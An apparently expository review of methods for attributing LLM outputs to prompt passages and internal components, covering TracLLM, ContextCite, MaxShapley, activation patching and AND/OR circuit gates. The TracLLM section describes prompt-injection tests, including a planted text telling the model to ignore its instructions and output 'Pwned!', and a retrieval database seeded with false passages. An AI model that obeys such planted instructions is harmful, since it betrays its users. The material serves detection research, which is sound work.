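Two attribution methods from 2024 are common points of comparison. ContextCite fits a linear formula to the effects of random deletions. AttriBoT, by Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, approximates the effect of removing each passage on its own. It saves computation by reusing stored results, testing groups of passages before their members, and using a smaller model in place of a larger one.

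Trinh and colleagues ran both, along with TracLLM and TokenShapley, which works from a model's internal representations, on the 7,410 validation questions of HotpotQA. The first number in each cell is the fall in the response's log-probability after the top-ranked part of the prompt is removed. The second is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), a rank correlation between a method's predicted effects of random deletions and the actual effects.

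| Method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 41.7, 0.87 | 45.2, 0.87 | 26.5, 0.77 |
| AttriBoT | 23.3, 0.76 | 92.2, 0.85 | 27.0, 0.75 |
| TracLLM | 22.3, 0.71 | 88.7, 0.81 | 25.8, 0.73 |
| TokenShapley | 0.9, 0.12 | 3.5, 0.12 | 1.2, 0.11 |

ContextCite has the highest LDS on all three models. Trinh and colleagues point out that this measure favors ContextCite, which fits its formula to the same kind of random deletion. The fall after one removal should likewise favor AttriBoT, which approximates exact single removal. No method that scores the same parts of a prompt can beat exact single removal on this measure, because exact single removal finds the part whose removal causes the largest fall. Yet ContextCite's figure on Llama 3 8B is almost twice AttriBoT's. Either AttriBoT's approximation works badly on that model or the methods divided the prompts differently.

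A method can also have a high LDS without capturing that the model needs two passages together. When only one passage is present, ContextCite's formula predicts a middling score for both conjunctive pairs, where the model needs both passages, and redundant pairs, where either is enough. The actual score is 0 for a conjunctive pair and 1 for a redundant pair, yet the rank correlation between predicted and actual scores across the four runs is 0.82 in both cases. A method with an LDS of 0.87 on HotpotQA may therefore be unable to distinguish the two kinds of pair.

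Some current research still aims to estimate the effect of removing one part of the prompt at a time. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* defends this choice partly by arguing that fitted formulas can fail when parts of the prompt interact. Methods such as SPEX and ProxySPEX measure those interactions directly.

### TracLLM finds both kinds of pair

Removing passages one at a time from a prompt of 200 takes at least 200 runs. TracLLM, a method by Wang and colleagues, shortens the search by scoring groups of passages. To find five passages, it starts with eight groups of 25, keeps the five highest-scoring groups, and splits each in half. It repeats this until every group contains one passage, which takes six rounds. TracLLM can score the groups by adding them one at a time in a random order. With one order per round, this takes at most 58 runs in total, compared with 200 for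 adding all the passages individually.

Wang and colleagues give an example of an attack that needs two passages. One planted text says that Bob's favourite phrase is "Pwned!", and the other tells the model to ignore its instructions and output Bob's favourite phrase. If the two texts fall in different groups, each group has a large effect when the other is already in the prompt, so both groups survive the first round. Wang and colleagues prove that the search with Shapley scores always finds a whole set of passages if all of them are required or if any one is enough, provided it may return at least that many passages. The proof doesn't cover mixtures such as A AND (B OR C).

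A mistake in an early round of the search matters more when two passages are required together than when they are redundant. Later rounds use only the groups that the search has kept. If the search drops one of two required passages, the other no longer has any effect, so the search will probably drop it too. With redundant passages, losing one makes the other more important.

TracLLM also averages only the largest effects it measures, such as the top fifth, so required and redundant passages both score 1.

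When the answer needs passage A and at least one of B and C, adding B has an effect in only one of the six possible orders of adding the passages. B's ordinary Shapley value is therefore 1/6, but its average over the fifth of orders where it has the most effect is 0.83, which makes it much harder to overlook. The same average is 1 for A and 0.83 for C. All three scores are exactly the same when the answer needs either A alone or both B and C, although removing A stops the answer only in the first case.

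Averaging only the top fifth of a passage's measured effects biases its score upward when the measurements are noisy. If an irrelevant passage's measured effects vary randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05, their full average is close to zero, but the average of the top fifth is about 0.07. The irrelevant passage therefore gets a positive score, which makes weak but real effects harder to recognise.

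TracLLM can also combine several attribution methods by taking each passage's highest score. Removing one passage at a time gives each passage a score of 1 if both are needed, and 0 if either is enough on its own. Inserting one passage at a time gives the reverse. Taking the higher score gives 1 in both cases, but a user who kept the two scores separate could tell the cases apart.

The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and measured how well each method found malicious passages. In one set, Wang and colleagues inserted the same instruction to give a particular wrong answer at five places in a long document. In another, they added five false passages per question to a database that the model searched. The table shows precision, the share of the returned passages that were malicious.

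| Method | MuSiQue with inserted instructions | HotpotQA with planted passages |
|---|---|---|
| Single insertion | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Single removal | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Shapley estimate | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| ContextCite | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.80 |

MuSiQue and HotpotQA consist of multi-hop questions, but the outputs traced here are the attackers' wrong answers, and one malicious passage is usually enough to produce one. The experiments therefore test whether a method can find redundant passages. Single removal does badly because removing one malicious passage leaves four others. Single insertion does as well as TracLLM on MuSiQue and takes about 4 seconds per case, compared with about 404 for TracLLM. The results are good evidence that TracLLM finds redundant passages, but the evidence that it finds required ones comes from the proof and the "Pwned!" example.

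### Searching for a set to remove

In *XPrompt*, Chang, Cao and colleagues (2024) search directly for the k tokens that, when masked together, most reduce the probability of the original output. Their method is also known as JoPA (joint prompt attribution). In their example prompt, "Write a story about the doctor and his patient", removing either "doctor" or "patient" changes little because the model can infer one from the other, but masking both should change the story.

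The search starts by masking the k tokens with the largest gradients. It then repeatedly swaps a masked token for an unmasked one and keeps the swap if the output becomes less likely. Chang and colleagues applied the method to the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna.

With k = 2, this goal suits a redundant pair, because only masking both members removes the output. It suits a required pair less well, because masking "Alice is taller than Bob" alone already prevents the answer. Masking that passage and an irrelevant one therefore scores as well as masking both required passages. In practice, small differences in probability would decide which set the method returns.

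The search can also miss a perfectly redundant pair. If it starts with two irrelevant tokens masked, swapping in one member of the pair doesn't make the output less likely, so the search rejects the swap. It would have to swap in both members at once to find the pair, but it changes only one token at a time. The method works better with partly redundant inputs, such as "doctor" and "patient", where masking either one lowers the probability a little.

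### MaxShapley pays for the best single source

Some researchers use attribution to divide payments among the publishers whose pages a search system retrieves. Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025), in *MaxShapley*, avoid rerunning the search model for every combination of pages. A second language model splits the answer into key points and rates how well each source supports each point. The value of a set of sources I is

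U(I) = Σ wⱼ max vᵢⱼ,

where vᵢⱼ is source i's rating for key point j, the maximum is over the sources in I, and wⱼ is the weight of the key point. Each point counts only its best source. The method then divides the total by Shapley value, which is quick to compute for this formula.

The formula cannot represent two sources that support a point only together. For one key point with ratings v₁ and v₂, the interaction term is

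max(v₁, v₂) − v₁ − v₂ = −min(v₁, v₂).

This is never positive, and neither is a sum of such terms with positive weights. A conjunctive pair has an interaction term of +1. The table applies the formula to several ways of rating the passages about Alice, Bob and Charlie.

| Pair and key points | Ratings | Value of both | Credit for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required; one point, "Alice is taller than Charlie" | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
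| Required; the same point with partial ratings | ½ and ½ | ½ | ¼ |
| Required; each passage's fact is a separate point | 1 for its own point, 0 for the other | 1 | ½ |
| Redundant; one point | 1 and 1 | 1 | ½ |

If the model answers only "Alice", a strict rater may give neither passage any credit. If the model also writes out both comparisons, each passage can support its own key point and earn half of the total. The payments therefore depend on how much reasoning the model shows, even if it used the passages in the same way both times. With separate key points, the method adds up the passages' contributions as if they were independent, although the answer requires both.

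Even so, MaxShapley did well on multi-hop questions. With GPT-4.1 nano as the rater on MuSiQue, the sources it identified had a Jaccard overlap of 0.88 with those human annotators marked as relevant (the number of sources on both lists divided by the number on at least one). It used 5.4% of the tokens exact Shapley values required. KernelSHAP, which Patel and colleagues describe as the best earlier approximation, needed 15 times as many tokens as MaxShapley for similar quality.

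This result is compatible with the formula's limitation. A rater can give a linking passage partial credit because it is relevant, and the overlap measures only which sources receive credit, not how they combine. MaxShapley never reruns the search model with a source removed. It measures what could support the answer, which may be reasonable for payments but doesn't show what the model needed.

Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley Context Pruning*, use Shapley values to decide which retrieved sentences to keep in a prompt. They found that removing one sentence at a time gives duplicated sentences scores close to zero. They instead compute Shapley values for a small neural network that estimates how useful a set of sentences is, so the values describe that network rather than the model that answers the question.

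During training, the network learns to give the annotated supporting sentences higher Shapley values than the others. Shapley values are the same for conjunctive, redundant and additive pairs, so the network can't learn from this objective which kind of pair it has, but it can still learn which sentences to keep when there is room for both.

### Passages that the model already knows

A fact the model learned in training acts like another passage that the tester can't remove. Trinh and colleagues studied this by fine-tuning three models on documents about cybersecurity. They then used 1,987 questions with six passages each, three from the training documents and three from documents the models had never seen.

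Agreement between the passage rankings before and after the fine-tuning ranged from 0.34 to 0.56, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and the top few places carry most of the weight. Scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM generally fell after the fine-tuning, while TokenShapley's changed only slightly.

Trinh and colleagues consider this instability a fault, because a passage that supports the answer still supports it after the model has learned the same fact. Their objection is reasonable if the scores are meant to identify evidence a reader could check. But a necessity test should give a lower score once the model can answer without the passage, so the same scores can't serve both purposes.

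They also tried to use the scores to label each passage as new or already known. With equal numbers of each, guessing would be right half the time. The best method was right 52% of the time.

The same experiment shows that passages can be sufficient without being fully necessary. On Qwen3-32B, the three passages that TracLLM ranked highest produced the same accuracy gain as the full set of six. Removing those three eliminated only 44% of that gain. The other passages evidently contained much of the same information, so these questions, too, mostly test redundancy.

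### Why invented facts give a cleaner test

Yun and colleagues built CRiT-QA to prevent models from answering from memory. They started with MuSiQue questions and wrote out each chain of facts, such as a film, its distributor and the distributor's founder. A language model then replaced every fact after the starting point with a fictional one and rewrote the passages to match. The question stayed the same, but its answer was now a made-up name.

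For a chain of three facts, they also added three misleading chains, which diverged from the correct one at the first, second or third step. The false answers were of the same type as the true one, so a model could no longer find the answer by picking the only person or the only county in the prompt. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the expected one.

| Material in the prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemini-2.5-Pro |
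|---|---|---|
| Original passages | 35.0 | 59.1 |
| Passages with invented facts | 24.8 | 50.9 |
| Invented facts and false trails | 19.3 | 47.7 |
| Question alone, invented answer expected | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Yun and colleagues also report a lower score, 44.3, for Gemini in the setting with invented facts and false trails. The zeros in the last row matter most for a necessity test because they mean that any correct answer must depend on the passages. If one passage is removed, the model can't make up for it by answering from memory.

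The zeros don't rule out the possibility that a model can answer from a single passage. It could guess the right founder from the last passage in the chain, though the false trails make this harder. Runs with one passage missing would show how often this happens, but CRiT-QA's published comparison includes only runs with the complete chain or none of it.

The fall from the first row to the second may mean that memory helped with the original passages, or that it interfered with the invented ones. The questions still start from real people and films, so the new facts contradict what a model may know. On one set of questions, Zhang and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B answered 86.4% correctly from the original text but only 34.5% when the text contradicted real-world knowledge. No model in their study exceeded 55% on the contradicting version, even with instructions to rely only on the text.

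This makes a changed answer more informative than an unchanged one in a contradiction test. If the answer changes to match the altered passage, the model used that passage. If the answer stays the same, the model may have ignored the passage, or it may have processed it but relied on what it learned in training. Passages about invented people and films avoid this conflict.

### A protocol for two passages

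The following test uses an invented film and its distributor. The question is who founded the company that distributed *Harrow Light*.

- Linking passage: "Corvane Pictures distributed *Harrow Light*."
- Answer passage: "Odette Marsh founded Corvane Pictures."
- Decoy: "Tomas Wren founded Pellin Films."

1. **Closed-book run.** Ask the question with no passages and invite the model to answer from memory. If it gives the expected answer, choose other names. This run needs its own instruction, because a model told to use only the documents may know the answer but decline to give it.
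2. **Four context runs.** Use one instruction throughout and include neither of the first two passages, only one of them, or both. Keep the decoy in every run. Put an unrelated passage of similar length in place of each missing one, so that the length of the prompt doesn't change.
3. **Contradicting replacements.** Start from the prompt with both passages and change one fact at a time. First make Pellin Films the distributor of *Harrow Light*. Then restore that passage and make Ilan Roake the founder of Corvane Pictures.
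4. **Repeats.** Run each prompt several times at the normal temperature and count the answers. Repeat the test with new names and with the passages in the opposite order.

The table compares a model that combines the passages with one that simply picks the name of a founder.

| Run | Combines both passages | Picks any founder |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | No answer | No answer |
| Neither | No answer | Wren |
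| Linking passage only | No answer | Wren |
| Answer passage only | No answer | Marsh or Wren |
| Both | Marsh | Marsh or Wren |
| Both, Pellin Films as distributor | Wren | Marsh or Wren |
| Both, Roake as founder of Corvane | Roake | Roake or Wren |

The run with Pellin Films as distributor is especially useful because it changes only the link and leaves both founders' names where they were. A model that switches from Marsh to Wren must therefore have used the linking passage. The decoy is necessary because without it the prompt would not include Pellin Films' founder, and a model that stopped answering might only be reacting to an incomplete prompt.

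The passages are jointly required for a model if Marsh appears reliably with both and rarely in the other three context runs. The contradicting runs check that the model follows the facts and isn't just reacting to a missing passage. The four context runs are still needed because a model can follow a passage it doesn't need.

Seven prompts with 20 runs each make 140 runs per question, which is enough to detect large effects but not to estimate an interaction term precisely. Changing the order of the passages is worth the extra runs because Meng and colleagues found that models did worse when the answer passage came before the linking one. They found this in cases where the model had failed to name the link when asked directly, so the effect may be smaller on other questions.

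The same material can test an attribution method. A second version of the prompt would contain two passages that each say Marsh founded the distributor of *Harrow Light*. A method that finds both passages in both versions is useful for tracing sources, but it detects whether the passages are needed together only if its results differ between the versions.

### What models say about their sources

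Asking the model which passages it relied on would be much easier. Wang and colleagues included this method in their comparison, asking Llama-3.1-8B to cite the passages behind its answers. When attackers had planted false passages, 61% to 74% of the cited passages were malicious. When attackers had inserted instructions, only 21% to 25% were, compared with at least 94% for TracLLM. An instruction that controls a model's answer may also affect what it cites.

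Models' accounts can also understate how often they need two inputs together, as in the film-genre experiments by Javadov and colleagues.

In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) investigated how a model explains where its answer came from. They gave four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters a one-sentence document and a simple question, such as what the capital of France is. After each model answered, they asked it whether the answer had come from the document or from its own knowledge.

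As a model reads and writes, it stores intermediate results for each token in a key-value cache, which it uses when producing later tokens. After the model answered, Afendulev and colleagues deleted or replaced the document's part of this cache. The model's account of its source never changed, even though it could quote the replacement document when asked. They then copied in the cached results for the question and answer from another run, which had the same question and answer but a different document. The model's account then matched the other run in every case.

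The model's account therefore depends on what it computed while answering, not on a second look at the document. This counts in favour of such accounts, since the model could instead have picked the more plausible-looking source afterwards. The experiment included only runs where the answer and the account started out as expected, which was at least 92% of runs in most conditions. Each answer came from a single fact, so the result doesn't show whether a model can correctly report that it needed two passages.

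Even in this simple setting, the models' account of their source doesn't match a necessity test. When the document says that Paris is the capital of France, the models answer "Paris" and name the document as the source. When the document is about snow, they still answer "Paris" but name their own knowledge. The first document therefore wasn't necessary, since deleting it would leave the answer unchanged. The models may have used it anyway, but Afendulev and colleagues say that their experiments don't distinguish between using a document and merely having relevant evidence available.

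## How are jointly required parts found inside a model?

Afendulev and colleagues changed a model's account of its source by copying stored results from one run into another. Researchers use the same kind of copying, called activation patching, to find which internal parts of a model an output depends on. A part can be a whole layer, an attention head or a single neuron. Its activation is the number or numbers it produces for a given prompt. Like two passages, two parts can be jointly required, redundant or additive.

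### Copying one activation between two runs

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the procedure with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in":

1. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite one activation with the saved value and let the later parts recompute from there.
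3. Check how far the output has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".
4. Repeat for every other part of interest.

Both prompts are English sentences about the location of a landmark. A part that only handles English has much the same activation in both runs, so patching it does little. Deleting it by setting its activation to zero could damage the output simply because the model needs to process English. Patching is therefore more precise than deletion, but its results apply only to what differs between the two prompts.

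The clean prompt produces the output under study, and the corrupted prompt is an altered version that doesn't. Noising copies an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run, which tests whether the part is necessary. Denoising copies an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run, which tests whether the part is sufficient to restore the output. Noising and denoising are the internal counterparts of single removal and single insertion. The table shows the effect of patching one of two parts that feed into a third.

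| The third part needs | Noising one part | Denoising one part |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Output lost | No change |
| Either | No change | Output restored |
| The sum of the two | Output weakened | Output partly restored |

The last row requires a measure that detects partial effects. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers, because each part of a transformer adds its result to a running total from which the model computes the logits. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

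### From "Nobel Peace" to "Prize"

A circuit is a set of parts and connections that together produce a particular behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda invent a simple circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer responds to the combination of the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompt consists of random words.

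| Patched part | Noising | Denoising |
|---|---|---|
| Representation of "Nobel" at the start | "Prize" lost | No change |
| Representation of "Peace" at the start | "Prize" lost | No change |
| Head that copies "Nobel" | "Prize" lost | No change |
| Neuron that combines the words | "Prize" lost | "Prize" restored |

Noising finds every component that carries either word, while denoising finds only the neuron. The neuron's clean activation already reflects both words, so copying it alone into the corrupted run restores the output. Copying only the head's activation supplies "Nobel" but leaves the other word random, so the output isn't restored. Someone who used only denoising could miss the head and conclude that the neuron alone produces the output.

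The result also depends on which words the tester corrupts. Suppose the corrupted prompt replaces "Nobel" but keeps "Peace". Denoising the head now restores "Prize", because "Peace" is still in the prompt. The head therefore looks sufficient by itself, although it looks jointly required when both words are corrupted. When only "Nobel" is replaced, neither noising nor denoising detects the starting representation of "Peace", because it is the same in both runs. To find the parts that combine two passages, a tester has to corrupt both. Corrupting one at a time still helps show which part depends on which passage.

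Noising has a different weakness because it can't distinguish successive steps in a chain from jointly required inputs. Noising either the head or the neuron disrupts the output, although the neuron only uses what the head provides. Path patching can reveal this chain by letting a patch affect only one chosen later part. In the example, denoising the connections from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron restores "Prize". If the tester noises everything else instead, the connection from the head to the neuron also has to stay clean.

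### Labelling connections as AND, OR or ADDER

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) search for the important connections (edges) in a circuit twice, once by noising and once by denoising. They then label the edges by comparing the results. Edges that enter the same part form a gate, and the AND, OR and ADDER gates correspond to the conjunctive, redundant and additive cases.

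| Found by noising | Found by denoising | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | AND |
| No | Yes | OR |
| Yes | Yes | ADDER |

They checked the labels on GPT-2 small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". For each part that receives edges, they removed one or two of its incoming edges at random, repeated this 30 times, and measured the change in the model's output probabilities. Removing two AND edges had about the same effect as removing one, while removing two ADDER edges had a much larger effect. Removing a single OR edge had little effect. Comparing one removal with two gives the most useful evidence, because the labelling rule already implies that a single AND edge matters and a single OR edge doesn't.

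The gates were also consistent with what the attention heads do. AND gates usually joined heads with different functions. For example, induction heads, which continue patterns from earlier in the text, needed input from both heads that detect repeated words and heads that attend to the previous word. OR gates nearly always joined heads with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one later head.

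However, each corrupted prompt changed only one word, such as the second "John" to "Alice". As the "Nobel Peace" example shows, a part that combines a changed word with an unchanged one can then seem to need only the changed one. The labels describe how the model processes that change and can miss other inputs that the output needs.

### Which searches recover which gates

Chen and colleagues compare three kinds of search. A greedy search removes edges one at a time and restores an edge only if its removal has a large effect. Linear estimation uses gradients to estimate each edge's effect while all the other edges stay in place. The third learns a mask, a set of numbers that determine which edges to keep, and penalises masks that keep too many. All three recover complete ADDER gates in either direction, but they differ on the other two gate types.

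| Search | AND edges, noising | OR edges, noising | AND edges, denoising | OR edges, denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | All | Some | Some | All |
| Linear estimation | All | None | None | All |
| Learned mask | All | Some | Some | All |

A greedy noising search finds only one edge of a two-edge OR gate. The edge it finds depends on the order of the search, just as the result depended on order when passages were deleted one by one. With a learned mask, the edge found depends on the mask's starting values.

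These partial recoveries lead to wrong labels. A greedy denoising search similarly finds one edge of a two-edge AND gate, while noising finds both. The edge that appears in both searches gets the label ADDER, even though the two edges have the same role. By the same reasoning, one edge of a two-edge OR gate gets the label ADDER. Linear estimation avoids this problem because it finds either all the edges of a gate or none.

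Gates that mix AND and OR are harder still to identify. Suppose the output needs A and at least one of B and C. Noising one part at a time finds only A, and denoising one at a time finds nothing, so B and C get no label. A greedy search that tests A, B and C in that order finds A and C by noising, and B and C by denoising. It therefore labels A as AND, B as OR and C as ADDER, even though B and C are interchangeable. Chen and colleagues limit their analysis to gates that feed the output directly, because intermediate gates make the effects hard to separate.

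Their account explains why circuit searches often give different results. The smallest circuit that reproduces the output contains every AND and ADDER edge but only one edge from each OR gate. The smallest circuit whose removal destroys all the gates' effects contains every OR and ADDER edge but only one edge from each AND gate. These two circuits correspond to the minimal sufficient and minimal breaking sets of passages. A noising search that aims for a small circuit has to choose one edge from each OR gate arbitrarily, so repeating it can give a different circuit.

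Chen and colleagues tested this by extracting 30 circuits with different random seeds. For circuits of 1,000 edges on the Mary-and-John task, combining the two kinds of patching reduced the average difference between circuits by about 90 edges for learned masks, 22 for greedy search and 5 for linear estimation. This is good evidence that noising alone leaves out interchangeable edges. Removing the combined circuits also damaged the output more than removing noising-only circuits of the same size. But the combined circuits generally reproduced the model's output about as well as the noising-only ones, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes a practical advantage hard to demonstrate.

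### Thresholds affect the proportions of gates

Each search needs a cutoff for how many edges to keep. If the noising search keeps many more edges than the denoising search, some ADDER edges appear only in the noising search and are mislabeled as AND. Chen and colleagues kept a noising circuit at 100 edges and varied the denoising circuit from 60 to 140. Their AND-gate error was high when the denoising circuit was much smaller, and their OR-gate error rose when it was much larger. Both errors were acceptable when the circuits were about the same size, so Chen and colleagues used similar sizes throughout.

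However, matching the sizes exactly forces the numbers of AND and OR labels to be equal, whatever the model is like. If two circuits have 100 edges each and share 60, then 40 edges remain in each, which gives 40 AND labels and 40 OR labels. Chen and colleagues matched the sizes only approximately, so their counts can differ, but a model with many AND gates and few OR gates would still be hard to recognise.

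The measured proportions also varied with the search method. Greedy search produced nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER edges, linear estimation produced noticeably fewer OR edges, and learned masks produced mostly ADDER edges. The model and tasks were the same for all three methods, so these proportions are weak evidence of how common each gate is in GPT-2 small.

ADDER gates contributed most to the output, while AND and OR gates contributed similar, smaller amounts. Chen and colleagues also divided each gate's contribution equally among its edges. If an AND gate has two edges and a contribution of 0.8, each edge gets 0.4. Removing either edge loses the full 0.8, so the equal share understates the effect of removal, as Shapley values do.

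### Circuits change with further training

A label applies only to the version of the model the researchers tested. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, used the gate-based method to follow circuits in Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B during fine-tuning. The circuits changed even on tasks where the model had answered every training example correctly before fine-tuning. Connections involving attention changed more than those involving the MLP layers. MLP layers process each position separately, and earlier research associates them with stored facts.

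These changes matter to anyone who uses a circuit to decide which parts of a model to train. On arithmetic, training only the 800 components identified by the circuit search worked no better than training 800 random ones, although both worked better than training the whole model. Using the circuit found after ordinary fine-tuning gave better results, which supports the explanation that the original circuit was out of date. For making a model forget hazardous biological knowledge, the identified components did slightly better than random ones, with a forgetting score of 73.6% compared with 71.6%. The study measured changes in the strength of each edge's effect, so it does not show how often an AND gate becomes an OR gate.

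### Backup parts and missed causes

Removing a part can also change what the other parts do during the same run. In the Mary-and-John task, certain attention heads copy "Mary" to the output. Heimersheim and Nanda describe earlier work in which removing one of these heads caused a backup head, which normally contributes little, to take over. This is preemption, because the first head normally keeps the backup head from taking over.

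Backups usually replace only part of the lost contribution. Heimersheim and Nanda cite research on this "Hydra effect" which found that backups restore about 70% of it. If a head normally adds 1 to the right answer's logit, removing it then lowers the logit by only about 0.3. That drop is still large enough to detect, but a tester who takes it as the head's normal contribution underestimates that contribution by a factor of more than three.

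Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that counterfactual tests have a general weakness, because a search that changes one part at a time misses redundant causes. In his example, two neurons each push a third close to its maximum. The third neuron's activation is only slightly higher with both active than with one, so removing just one has little effect.

Backups are easier to find than redundant parts that are active at the same time. Once a tester has found the main head, removing it makes the backup's effect visible. When two redundant neurons are both active, neither stands out in the first search. Mueller recommends that testers also activate parts that are normally inactive, which is the idea behind denoising. He argues that missing even a few parts matters, because models may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others. A search that misses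 redundant parts would then give a biased picture as well as an incomplete one.

Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had demonstrated simultaneous redundancy of this kind in large language models. He expected that when several causes produce the same effect, their contributions would often add together, in which case removing any one would measurably change the result. The OR gates in GPT-2 small are some evidence of redundancy, but that model is small and the labels are imperfect.

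Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for redundancy in larger models. They used 2,000 prompts per model, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", where the correct completion is "German". For each prompt, they searched for a path, meaning a small set of layers that could process the name well enough to produce the answer. At the other layers up to the end of the path, they substituted activations from a prompt about Bill Gates. They called a path minimal if leaving out any one of its layers made the model fail to produce the answer, so the layers within a minimal path are jointly required.

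They then ran a second search that let the path end in a later layer.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of the first path | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Average length of the alternative path | 9.47 | 10.47 |
| Prompts with a different alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Prompts where a mixture of the two paths also worked | 35.4% | 32.8% |

The lengths include the initial representation of the name. For most facts, then, the model could reach the answer through more than one set of layers. There may be more redundancy than the search found, because it was greedy and looked for only two paths per prompt. But different paths can share layers, and a layer that every path uses is still necessary.

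Hochman and colleagues also say it is unclear whether the model uses the alternative paths when nobody intervenes. Their results show that the model can retrieve a fact in several ways, but not that it uses several at once, so Mueller's question about simultaneous redundancy remains open.

### Why gradient estimates fail

Exact patching requires a separate run for every part. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that a prompt of 1,024 tokens gives 2.7 billion neuron activations to test in Chinchilla 70B, a language model from DeepMind. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two ordinary runs and one gradient calculation. For a part with activation a and an output score L, the estimate is

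(a in the corrupted run − a in the clean run) × ∂L/∂a,

with the slope ∂L/∂a taken from the clean run. This assumes that the slope stays the same all the way from the clean activation to the corrupted one.

Gates can violate that assumption. Suppose s is the number of active inputs and a gate produces

1 / (1 + exp(−10(s − 1.5))).

An example unit outputs about 0.99 with both inputs active and 0.01 with one, so it behaves like an AND gate. Its slope with both inputs active is only 0.07, because the curve has flattened near its maximum. Attribution patching therefore predicts that removing one input will lower the output by 0.07, but the actual drop is 0.99. This is how linear estimation can miss AND edges even when noising. Chen and colleagues list it in their table as recovering all of them, which is correct for their test gates because those are built from straight-line segments, with a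 constant slope between one and two inputs.

Attribution scores fail on OR gates for a different reason. When both inputs are active, the slope is nearly zero, and so is the true effect of removing just one input, so even a perfect estimate of that effect would not reveal the redundancy.

Kramár and colleagues found that flattening often caused missed effects in attention, where one position may already have nearly all the weight. Their improved method, AtP*, recalculates the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the later steps. This adds less computation than running the model two more times.

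AtP* also corrects for effects that nearly cancel. Suppose removing a head directly lowers the score by 1, but a backup restores 0.9, so the actual drop is 0.1. If the gradient overestimates the backup's effect by 10%, the predicted drop is only 0.01, and the head may fall below the cutoff. AtP* repeats the gradient calculation while blocking one layer at a time, which disrupts the cancellation, and then averages the absolute values of the estimates. The tester can then check the highest-ranked parts by exact patching.

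### Patching two parts at once

Comparing noising with denoising can suggest that a part belongs to an AND gate, but it doesn't identify the other members. Testers identify them by patching two parts together. In the "Nobel Peace" circuit, denoising both the head and the starting representation of "Peace" restores "Prize", while denoising either one alone does not. Similarly, noising two redundant parts together stops an output that noising either one alone does not stop.

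When a tester applies the four-run test for passages to parts inside a model, noising both parts can give a different result from fully corrupting the prompt, because the rest of the model still processes the clean prompt. For the head and the neuron that combines the words, the noising runs give an interaction term of 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, which suggests that the output needs both parts. The denoising runs give 1 − 0 − 1 + 0 = 0, because the neuron restores the output by itself. The two terms differ because the neuron depends on the head. A tester should therefore calculate both terms, or choose parts that don't feed into each other.

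The main obstacle is the computation needed to test so many combinations of parts. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. The 2.7 billion neuron activations in Kramár and colleagues' example form about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ pairs. Mueller suggests greedy searches over sets of parts as a compromise.

Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of the parts that remain after the first screening, to estimate how large any missed effects could be. Patching these subsets can also expose redundancy. If each subset contains a random half of the remaining parts, any given pair appears together in about a quarter of the subsets. An effect from patching a subset doesn't identify the pair responsible, so the tester still has to split the subset and test again.

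Another option is to test only pairs of edges that enter the same part, as Chen and colleagues did when checking their labels. A part with ten incoming edges has 45 such pairs. The search is much shorter, but it misses redundant parts that affect the output through separate routes.
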